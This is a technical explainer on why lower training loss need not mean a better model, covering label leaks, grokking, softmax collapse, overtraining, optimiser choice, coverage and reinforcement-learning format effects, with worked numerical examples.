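A label can leak into the input in an obvious way, as when a model that predicts whether a train will be late is given the number of minutes of delay. In language model training, labels usually leak because the code doesn't shift the targets by one place. Each target should be the next token, but without the shift it is the current token, which the model only has to repeat. A loss before training that is far below the loss from guessing uniformly, about 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary, suggests a leak.

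A faulty attention mask has a similar effect. A correct mask gives every later position an attention weight of zero. Without it, the model can read the next token directly from the input. That token doesn't exist yet when the model is generating text, so a model with a nearly perfect loss can still produce nonsense.

Padding consists of meaningless tokens added to the shorter texts in a batch, and a model quickly learns to predict them. If an answer has 50 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats, and the program also counts 450 padding tokens with a loss near zero, the reported loss is about 0.2 nats.

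Including the prompt in the average loss can hide a missing skill. In the format Frydenlund used, for a graph with five arms of five nodes, the prompt takes about 64 tokens and the answer takes five. Learning to choose the right arm would lower the loss by 0.32 nats (1.61 ÷ 5) when averaged over the answer, but by only 0.02 nats (1.61 ÷ 69) when averaged over all the tokens. The node names in the prompt are random, so no model can predict them well, and Frydenlund counts only the answer.

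Duplicates across the training and held-out sets make held-out loss too low. If the model has memorised 30% of the held-out examples and has a loss of 3.0 nats on the rest, the measured loss is about 2.1. Near-copies can have the same effect. One project on chest X-rays randomly divided 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, so many patients could appear in both sets. A network might then do well by recognising patients. Dividing the data by patient prevents this.

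If the live system uses a different prompt template from the one used in training, the loss won't reveal it, because training and held-out examples share the training format. Chat models usually learn from text in which special markers separate the question from the answer. If the live system leaves these out, the model may continue the question instead of answering it. A mismatch in the tokenizer, the program that converts text into numbered tokens, is worse because the same number can then stand for a different word. Running the greedy test on the same training examples, once through the training code's format and once through the live system, can locate either fault. If only the live system fails, the model itself is probably fine.

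## Growing confidence, plateaus and late generalisation

Even when the data and code are sound, a model can lower its loss without changing any of its answers, just by becoming more confident. Take a question with two possible answers. If the correct answer's score is ahead of the other by m, the model gives it the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A lead of 2.2 gives a probability of 90% and a loss of 0.105 nats. Doubling both scores leaves the answer unchanged but doubles the lead, which raises the probability to 98.8% and cuts the loss to 0.012 nats.

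Greater confidence also increases the loss on wrong answers. Suppose a model gets every training question and 90% of held-out questions right, always with 90% confidence in the answer it chooses. Doubling its scores lowers the training loss from 0.105 to 0.012 but raises the held-out loss from 0.325 to 0.452. Neither accuracy changes, so a rising held-out loss doesn't always mean the model has become worse at the task.

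### When rounding stops learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that this scaling becomes dominant once a small network has fitted its training data. Their main task was addition modulo 113, where the network must add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained on 40% of the 12,769 possible sums and held out the rest.

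If such a network has L layers and no added constants, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies every score by c^L, so increasing the parameters of a three-layer network by 26% doubles its scores. Soon after the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up all the parameters together. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

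The growing scores eventually exceed what ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can handle accurately, because it keeps only about seven significant digits. Once the lead m passes about 16.6, e^(−m) is roughly 0.00000006, and rounding removes it when the program adds it to 1. The computed probability is then exactly 1 and the loss exactly zero, so the correct answer's score receives no gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse, after the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities.

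They trained without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Held-out accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began. The collapse began later in 64-bit arithmetic. With small training sets, it began before held-out accuracy had risen at all. Deliberately setting the same gradients to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way, which is good evidence that the rounding is the cause.

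One of their remedies, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows far more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With StableMax, networks generalised on three standard tasks without weight decay, though still long after fitting the training data. The other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each gradient g that points along the current parameters θ:

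$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta \cdot g}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

Blocking the scaling itself eliminated the delay, and one network reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps. Rounding can therefore explain why some networks never generalise, and scaling helps explain why others generalise late.

Rounding also causes sudden jumps in the loss. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grokking or Glitching?* that the wrong answers' scores still receive tiny gradients after the collapse, because the program doesn't add those gradients to 1, which would round them away. The gradients no longer cancel across the answers, so the parameters drift. This drift reinforces itself until some examples fall back below the rounding threshold and their missing gradients return. The optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which by then is close to zero, so it takes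 a step about 50 times larger than the previous one and the loss jumps back to the level of guessing. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed these spikes.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, repaired the calculation directly. Standard programs compute the correct answer's gradient as p − 1, which rounds to zero. The equivalent expression

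$$-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

keeps the small number in the numerator, where it survives. On one modular task without weight decay, a spike cut held-out accuracy from 61% to 23% under the standard calculation, while the repaired version carried on to 85%.

Spikes don't always do harm. In Liu and colleagues' runs on modular division, held-out accuracy jumped with each spike. Barron and colleagues explain that in some networks a spike enlarges the parameters, which acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate. With weight decay, their repaired networks generalised sooner than standard ones but still late, so rounding can't be the only cause of the delay.

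### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues discovered and named this late generalisation in *Grokking* (2022). In their best-known run, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible equations. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about which numbers were larger or closer together.

The network fitted its training equations in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely changed until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step one million. Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell again. Following the usual advice to stop when held-out loss rises would therefore have ended training before held-out accuracy improved.

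Memorising was easy here, since at 3.6 bits per parameter the network could store its training answers more than 40 times over.

The delay before generalisation depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a task about combining permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the examples used for training, each one-percentage-point cut in that share raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would multiply that time by five to eight. With much larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes, but it isn't essential for generalisation, since the million-step run used none.

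How the inputs are encoded also matters. When Prieto and colleagues gave their network each number as a random 14-bit code instead of a separate input, memorising became harder and the delay before generalisation disappeared. Grokking is not specific to modular arithmetic, which is just a convenient task for observing it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the kind of artificial task where Power and colleagues had found it.

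### A cheaper general solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms. One memorises the training answers and the other applies the general rule. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and λ the strength of the decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters. In an invented example, if the memorising circuit needs parameters of size 10 for a given confidence and the general circuit needs 6, their penalties are 50λ and 18λ.

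The memorising circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn, and the training loss drops. The general circuit develops slowly. As it begins to contribute, training can shrink the memorising circuit and strengthen the general one, which lowers the penalty without losing confidence on the training data. Held-out accuracy rises as the general circuit takes over.

This explanation also implies that grokking should not happen when there are too few training examples. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the general circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Below some critical number of examples, memorising takes smaller weights than the general circuit, so the network should keep memorising.

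Varma and colleagues used this to predict a previously unreported effect, that a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on too small a subset of its data. In their experiments, held-out accuracy fell sharply to near zero once the subset was small enough. As they had also predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

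The researchers thought that training near the critical dataset size might leave a network with a mixture of the two circuits. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums, at least six settled at an intermediate accuracy, 83% in one case. Such runs are hard to produce because the critical size varies with the random starting parameters. The successful predictions are strong evidence for the theory when networks are trained with weight decay.

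### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, start from a different observation, that a network can fit its training data while its parameters hardly move. Its output is then approximately

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

where w₀ stands for the starting parameters. In this "lazy" regime the network only reweights the features that it happened to have at the start. In the "rich" regime the features themselves change to suit the task.

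Their main example has a target equal to half the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A network that keeps its starting features needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, while one that adapts its features needs on the order of D. For 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. If the number of examples is between these two, a lazy network first fits the training data but does badly on new inputs, then improves once its features have adapted.

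Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay before generalisation by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, the network can fit the training data with tiny parameter changes, so its features hardly change and the delay grows. The delay disappears when the constant is small, because the features have to change from the beginning. The same adjustment worked on handwritten digits and on a transformer learning modular addition.

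These results conflict with the idea that weight decay drives grokking. Kumar and colleagues used no weight decay in their main example, and the overall size of the parameters grew as the network generalised. It also grew in Prieto and colleagues' StableMax runs. Varma and colleagues admit that their explanation is incomplete here and suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits, but more slowly.

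The lazy-to-rich explanation also has gaps. It doesn't obviously explain why a network that has already learned the right features would abandon them when the training set shrinks. Generalisation can also be delayed without any change in features. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that this can happen in ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights and keeps the features fixed.

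Growing confidence can't fully explain late generalisation, since Kumar and colleagues found long delays before generalisation with a squared-error loss. Once a network has fitted its data, enlarging its outputs doesn't lower that loss.

Each account predicts a different way to shorten the wait:

- If efficiency is the cause, more weight decay or more data should help.
- If the features are changing too slowly, a smaller output scale should help.
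- If scaling is taking up the gradient, blocking it should help.

All of these remedies have worked in some experiments, so the success of one doesn't rule out the other explanations. Several mechanisms probably produce the same curve. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines two of them. In its account, the model first fits the training data quickly in the lazy regime, then drifts slowly towards smaller parameters while still fitting the data.

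### Progress behind a flat curve

In grokking, the training loss falls long before the skill appears. A network can also make progress while its loss and accuracy both look flat. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies this with sparse parity, a task in which the input is a string of n random bits and the answer depends on whether the number of ones in k secret positions is odd or even.

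With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Finding only some of them doesn't help, because a rule with two right positions and one wrong one is correct only half the time. Training used new random examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. Their loss and accuracy typically stayed at the level of guessing for a long time, then quickly became perfect.

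Barak and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the network searches at random until it gets lucky. None of a million runs on a small problem succeeded very early, as some random searches would. Runs that began with the same parameters took similar times to succeed even when they saw different examples. And during the plateau, the largest distance that any parameter had moved from its starting value kept growing in a way that it did not when the network trained on noise.

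They also proved that a simplified network must have such a plateau in its error rate. It splits the input into k blocks with one secret position in each, computes a weighted sum of every block and multiplies the sums together. Each bit is coded as +1 or −1 and each weight starts at 1. On average, only the weights on the secret positions change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three blocks, all three weights follow

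$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

with time scaled so that learning is complete at t = 1. The other positions act as noise. If each block has 10,000 positions, the noise is about 100 in size, so a secret weight has little effect on the answer until it is nearly that large:

| Share of training time | Weight on each secret position | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
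| 90% | 10 | 49.97% |
| 98% | 50 | 47% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 7% |

After 90% of the training time, the weights have grown tenfold but the error rate has hardly changed. Barak and colleagues proved that, with three or more blocks, the share of training time spent at an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

The proof covers an idealised network that trains continuously on the average gradient. For a more ordinary two-layer network, the researchers proved only that it learns the task when batches are so large that a single step reveals the secret positions. The evidence for hidden progress in ordinary networks with small batches is experimental, but it covers many network designs. When the researchers limited the training data to a small fixed set, they saw grokking on the same task.

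### Whether to stop or wait

A developer therefore can't tell from a flat capability curve whether to stop training or wait. In Varma and colleagues' experiment on modular addition, some runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised perfectly. But Power and colleagues found no generalisation on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within their training budget, even with 95% of the possible equations in the training set.

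*Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a 10.6-million-parameter model trained on simple arithmetic for 1.5 million steps, or about 24 hours. It reached about 98% accuracy on the kinds of sums it was trained on but got none of 40 held-out combinations of 5 and 7 right. This was a single run, and leaving that whole combination out of the training data makes the test harder than holding out random sums. Still, the result shows that longer training alone may not produce generalisation.

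Changing the conditions is often more informative than waiting. A developer can start a second run with more data and see whether the improvement comes earlier. In Power and colleagues' permutation task, one extra percentage point of data would shorten the wait by about 30%. The developer can also count the training examples whose computed loss is exactly zero. If most are at zero, rounding may have stopped the learning, and the loss calculation needs higher precision or the repaired formula.

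The scoring rule is worth checking, because one that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make steady improvement look like a plateau. Accuracy can also lag behind what a model has learned. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the weight on the useful feature may already be close to its ideal value while leftover weights on irrelevant inputs keep accuracy below the target. For modular addition, researchers can follow the general circuit directly with measures such as restricted and excluded loss, but these require knowing what the circuit computes.

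### Late generalisation in pretraining

Large language models train on most of their text only once and can memorise only a small part of it, so a long delay of the classic kind is unlikely. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because training loss then tracks test loss throughout. Delays for particular skills are still possible, and recent studies differ on how common they are.

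Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) make the best-known claim in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low, then compared groups of these passages with related benchmark questions. They found no overall grokking, but in mathematics, code and two kinds of question answering, benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many passages.

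This is weak evidence for grokking. A low loss on a passage doesn't show that the model has memorised it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can settle before the model has seen the passage. They also grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently, so the grouping itself produces a sharp rise at that checkpoint. The model was briefly fine-tuned before each benchmark test, which makes it harder to tell what the model had learned from pretraining alone. They also found that the model's routing patterns kept changing after the loss had settled, which is more interesting but doesn't establish that generalisation was delayed.

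In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison. They trained models with 35 million to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. They then separated the test items whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase did not.

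On five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on phrases from the training text before they reached it on other phrases. Random divisions of the same items rarely produced such a long lag. However, phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which would make them easier, and a random division doesn't control for that. The researchers had also selected patterns on which a delay could be measured, and a sixth pattern showed none. The experiment lasted 2,000 steps, so the delays were very short compared with the million-step run on modular division.

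In larger models, memorisation and generalisation seem to develop together, without a long delay between them. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examines word-for-word memorisation in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the mechanisms for this memorisation formed early, by around step 10,000, and the models' grammar scores levelled off during the same period.

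Grokking may matter more when developers reuse data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that when a model trained repeatedly on the same text, its performance sometimes fell and then rose again. The paper compares this to grokking but leaves open whether the cause is the same.

A model that begins to generalise during pretraining may later revert. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that language models repeatedly and suddenly switched between matching surface patterns and applying more general rules, even while their loss and benchmark scores looked stable. Averaging checkpoints did not remove the switching. The researchers suggest that general circuits compete for limited capacity with shallow ones learned earlier, and that the most recent training data may determine which circuits dominate. Some intermediate checkpoints generalised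 better on reasoning and alignment tests than the final model, so a developer who waits for late generalisation should also keep and test earlier checkpoints.

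## Later training stages: when lower loss gives a weaker model

An earlier checkpoint can also be a better starting point for further training. Most language models go through post-training before anyone uses them, so developers want the base model that will be strongest afterwards. The one with the lowest pretraining loss is often a good guess, but that loss does not measure how much a model will forget when its parameters change, or whether it can produce the good answers that reinforcement learning needs.

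### More pretraining, worse fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used published checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. They fine-tuned these checkpoints to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily on every benchmark up to three trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on three trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. This was no better than a model pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

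Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, meaning that beyond some point, more pretraining makes a model worse after it is later modified. The drop is only a few percent, so the name is rather strong. The effect also depends on the task. When the same checkpoints were trained to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving their results on that task but made them lose more of their text skills.

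OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to three trillion tokens. The smaller model began to decline after about 2.5 trillion, or 2,500 tokens per parameter. The experiment does not establish that this ratio sets the limit, but if it does, a model with seven billion parameters would reach the limit at 17.5 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama-3-8B.

The OLMo checkpoints all came from one run with a changing learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as amount of data. To separate the two, the researchers trained their own models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added random noise of the same size to each model's parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity.

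Early in pretraining, a model improves faster than this sensitivity grows. Later the sensitivity grows faster, so perplexity after adding the noise first falls and then rises. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, and the rise began earlier at higher rates. Choosing the best rate for each model helped only in some cases. Long pretraining still eventually hurt performance on the new task for two of six datasets and worsened perplexity on the original web text for four.

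Models forget partly because fine-tuning data differ from pretraining data. This distribution shift cannot be the whole explanation here, because the earlier and later checkpoints were fine-tuned on the same data. Random noise also revealed the growing sensitivity without any new data.

### How learning more can make a model more fragile

Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a network that multiplies its input by two parameter matrices, W₁ and W₂. Its target consists of separate features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > σ₃ and so on. When the parameters start small, the network learns the features in order from strongest to weakest.

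Learning feature n lowers the squared-error loss by σₙ². It also makes the parameters larger, and noise in one table then does more damage because the other table multiplies it. If the network has d inputs and the noise has standard deviation γ, the extra damage is 2dγ²σₙ. The loss after adding noise therefore changes by

$$\Delta L = 2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

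For example, if 2dγ² is 0.5, learning four features has these effects:

| Strength of the feature | Change in loss without noise | Extra damage from noise | Change in loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −4.00 | +1.00 | −3.00 |
| 1.0 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.06 |

The pretraining loss falls at every step, but the last two features make the network perform worse once noise is added. A feature's benefit shrinks with the square of its strength, while the extra damage shrinks only in proportion to the strength itself.

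Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Suppose the new task uses the same features at different strengths. Fine-tuning then moves each learned feature from its old strength to its new one, which raises the pretraining loss by the square of the difference. A feature the network never learned stays at zero. If the new task uses a feature at more than twice its old strength, learning it and then fine-tuning leaves a higher pretraining loss than never learning it.

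Springer and colleagues prove that extra pretraining eventually becomes harmful in this way if the new task differs enough from the old one. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained model delays the harm, but the model then learns the new task less well. The proof covers only linear networks and only the loss on the original task, so it shows the effect is possible but doesn't predict when it will occur in a real language model.

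### A better optimiser for loss, a worse one for fine-tuning

The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates, can also lower pretraining loss while producing a worse base model. AdamW has long been the standard for language models, but the newer Muon usually reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW on models with 30 million to 600 million parameters, in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. The researchers fine-tuned each base model with many settings and measured its loss on both the new task and the kind of text used in pretraining. The better base model is the one that can learn more of the new task while forgetting less.

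When the pretraining settings were tuned for the lowest loss, Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every data size. For a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 2.4 billion tokens, Muon also gave better results after fine-tuning on mathematics questions. With more pretraining data, AdamW gave better results after fine-tuning.

On the mathematics data, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter (about 9.6 billion tokens) for the smallest models and at only 10 (about 6 billion tokens) for the largest. A well-known rule for making the best use of computing power is to train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models reached the reversal well within an ordinary training run. The same trend appeared with instruction and music data. It also held when the pretraining settings were chosen for the best results after fine-tuning, so it was not just a side effect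 of tuning for loss.

They explain the reversal with a measure of how easily a disturbance can change the model's answer:

$$\text{margin-to-spread ratio} = \frac{\text{correct token's score} - \text{average score of the wrong tokens}}{\text{standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores}}$$

A model can have a lower loss but also a lower ratio of the correct token's lead to the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong tokens with scores that follow a bell curve. In one model, the correct token scores 14 points above their average and the standard deviation is 3, so the loss is about 0.07 nats and the ratio is 4.7. In a second model, the lead is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so the loss is higher, at about 0.29 nats, but the ratio is 5.0. The second model is therefore more robust to disturbances that are proportional to the spread.

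In the language models, Muon gave the higher ratio with little data, and AdamW did with a lot of data. The switch did not always happen at the same data size as the reversal after fine-tuning. The supporting proof covers a single update to a simple linear memory and uses plain gradient descent in place of AdamW, so the explanation is plausible but incomplete. The experiments are extensive, but they measure loss after fine-tuning rather than benchmark scores. Their largest model is also small by current standards.

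*No Second Run* (2026), the paper on 801-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 11.8 trillion tokens, reports that models' scores before post-training do not reliably predict how they will rank afterwards. The developers therefore fine-tune checkpoints briefly before judging them. The finished model, however, ranked behind one of three comparable base models and ahead of the other two both before and after all four received the same fine-tuning.

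### Coverage

Reinforcement learning also requires a model that already produces a good answer now and then, because it samples the model's answers and reinforces the ones that score well. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that this requirement explains much of the gap between pretraining loss and later performance.

Let π(y | x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the training data, and let π̂(y | x) be the model's probability for it. For a chosen number N, they define

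$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of responses in the data to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so a lower value means better coverage. Cross-entropy depends on the same ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the model, but it averages the logarithm of that ratio, so a few extreme cases can dominate it.

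The difference is easiest to see when every problem has one correct answer and the data always give that answer. In the invented example below, the loss covers the whole answer, and pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

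| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Loss in nats | Cov₁₀₀ | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% on every problem | 3.00 | 0% | 5% | 99.4% |
| B | 99% on nine problems in ten, 1 in 500 million on the other | 2.01 | 10% | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| C | 99% on 999 problems in 1,000, zero on the other | infinite | 0.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

Model B has a lower loss than model A and is far better on a single attempt. But with 16 attempts at each problem, model A finds at least one correct answer to 56% of the problems, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Model B will almost never solve the tenth of problems it fails on, however often it tries. Model C is excellent, but its average loss is infinite because of one problem in a thousand.

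Chen and colleagues prove that when a perfect grader picks the best of about N answers, the remaining error is of the same order as Covₙ. The connection to reinforcement learning is less certain, although other work suggests that best-of-N results are a good guide to what reinforcement learning can achieve.

A low loss does guarantee some coverage. Covₙ is at most K / ln(N/e), where K is the average loss on a whole response beyond what the uncertainty in the data accounts for. With K = 2 nats and N = 100, the bound is 55%, which is a weak guarantee. An excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which puts the bound above 100%.

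Next-token training tends to produce better coverage than this bound suggests. A model that makes a training response N times too unlikely has at least ln N nats of extra loss on it, so a model that does this often is unlikely to fit the data best. For a simple class of language models, Chen and colleagues prove that the best-fitting model's coverage hardly depends on response length, whereas its excess loss can grow in proportion to that length. The result assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly. Imitating the data also helps only if the data contain good answers to the task.

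In their experiment on a graph reasoning task, coverage still got worse at some checkpoints while the excess loss kept falling. When N was large, coverage predicted pass@N better than the loss did.

Coverage is hard to measure on ordinary text because nobody knows the true probability of each response. For tasks where a program can check the answers, pass@k with a large k is a practical substitute.

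### Robots that lose their rare successes

Robot training gives more direct evidence that coverage matters in a model that will be trained further. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained policies to imitate demonstrations, then improved them by reinforcement learning or further fine-tuning. To measure pass@k, they returned a simulated robot to the same starting position and let it try k times.

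Success on a single attempt usually peaked late in training, but pass@k for large k peaked earlier and then declined. In an invented example, an early policy succeeds 50% of the time from one starting position and 10% from another, while a later policy succeeds 70% and 1% of the time. The average success rate rises from 30% to 35.5%, but pass@10 falls from 82.5% to 54.8% because the later policy rarely succeeds from the harder position, even in ten attempts.

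Sun and colleagues compared the final checkpoint with an earlier one that had a similar success rate but a higher pass@k. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the earlier checkpoint produced a better policy, although its training loss had been higher.

In another test, they collected the same number of attempts from each checkpoint, added the successful ones to the demonstrations and trained a new policy on each combined dataset. On a threading task, the policy trained with data from the earlier checkpoint succeeded 37.1% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the one trained with data from the final checkpoint. On a task that involved putting away a mug, the rates were 55.8% and 50.2%. Successes from many different starting positions seem more useful than repeated successes from the easy ones.

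The cause was overfitting rather than distribution shift. Two policies, trained on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same task, made predictions on 600 other demonstrations. Their predictions first became more alike, then less alike as each policy increasingly fitted its own examples. Later checkpoints had lower training loss at every level of the noise that these diffusion policies learn to remove, but higher held-out loss when there was little noise. When half of the training signal came from newly generated examples, pass@10 no longer declined late in training, which supports the overfitting explanation.

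Among checkpoints with similar success rates, pass@k was a good guide to which would be the best start for reinforcement learning. It did not always identify the best one, because a much earlier checkpoint with a lower success rate sometimes overtook the others, though only after a great deal of reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block into place. In 100 attempts with each checkpoint, epoch 46 beat epoch 200 by 10 percentage points on single attempts and 20 on pass@5. This supports choosing the earlier checkpoint for immediate use, but the team did not continue with reinforcement learning on the real arm.

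The same problem can arise between two stages of post-training. Sun and colleagues cite studies of language models, including one by Kang and colleagues, in which better results after supervised fine-tuning did not always lead to better results after the next stage. One possible reason is a loss of coverage. If fine-tuning turns model A in the table above into model B, the score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 89%, but reinforcement learning can no longer improve the model on a tenth of the problems.

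### Later data that do not match the task

Distribution shift is a more likely explanation when a second training stage uses a different mixture of text. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes such a case in an 8.9-billion-parameter model that learns to predict both single tokens and short groups of tokens. During the first stage, on 5.73 trillion tokens, benchmark scores rose as the loss fell.

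The team tried three training set-ups for the second stage. Each successive set-up reached a lower final loss but scored worse on the benchmarks. The team suspects that the second-stage data did not match the benchmark tasks. Fitting such data more closely can make a model less suited to those tasks.

A comparison with OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary model trained on the same data, fits this explanation. After the first stage, the new model's loss was 0.091 nats lower than OLMo-3-7B's, and it scored 2.6 points higher on code. After the second stage, in which only about 10% of the data were code, its loss was still 0.027 nats lower, but it scored 0.7 points lower on code and 3.7 points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Its average over all benchmarks was still higher, by 0.6 points. The mismatch is a reasonable explanation, but confirming it would require a run with more code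 in the second stage.

The seven protein-trained models in *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* had nearly equal text losses, but their MMLU-Pro scores varied. This variation is weaker evidence of a difference in capability than it may appear. The test had only 350 questions, and the gap between the best model (267 correct) and the worst (254) is not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Three models had identical scores. All seven trained on the same mixture of tasks, so a mismatch between those tasks and the test would not by itself explain a difference in their scores.

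A larger change was that all seven models wrote shorter reasoning after the extra training, averaging between 331 and 379 tokens per question compared with the base model's 661. All seven also scored below the base model's 77.4%. Comparing their final text losses with one another could not reveal this change because it had happened to all of them.

### Better scores from a different answer format

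A change in how a model presents its answers can also look like a change in ability. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) examined a model for English and eight Indian languages before and after reinforcement learning. The training maximised a reward instead of lowering a prediction loss, but it raises the same question of whether doing better on the training objective means greater ability.

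The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 36 points. The test expects the final answer in a box, a standard piece of mathematical formatting. Counting all 5,000 problems equally gives a slightly smaller gain of 34.8 points:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a boxed answer | 55.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy when the answer was boxed | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy when it was not | 1.5% | 11.4% |
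| Overall accuracy | 51.0% | 85.8% |

The share of boxed answers rose by 36.4 points. Multiplying this by the original accuracy of 91.1% gives about 33.1 points, or 95% of the gain. Higher accuracy on boxed answers contributed only 1.4 points.

Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers, so this does not prove that the model learned only the format. If the unboxed answers were right as often as the boxed ones, the original model could already solve about 91% of the problems. If most were wrong or unfinished, much of the improvement was real. In either case, distribution shift is not needed to explain the gain.

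It may explain the losses in other languages. On XQuAD, which asks for a short answer taken from a supplied passage, the model's score rose 11.7 points in English and fell 19.3 in the Indian languages, under the same scoring rule. The reinforcement learning tasks were mostly in English, and none of the rewards depended on the language of the answer. Raj and colleagues suggest that the model improved in English even on tasks the training did not include, but improved in the other languages mainly on tasks similar to those in the training.

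They then trained a second version from the same starting point, adding tasks in Indian languages and a reward for using the requested script. It answered 32.0% of the XQuAD questions in Indian languages exactly right, compared with 12.9% for the first version, and kept the high MATH score. But it scored 13 points lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The two versions differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

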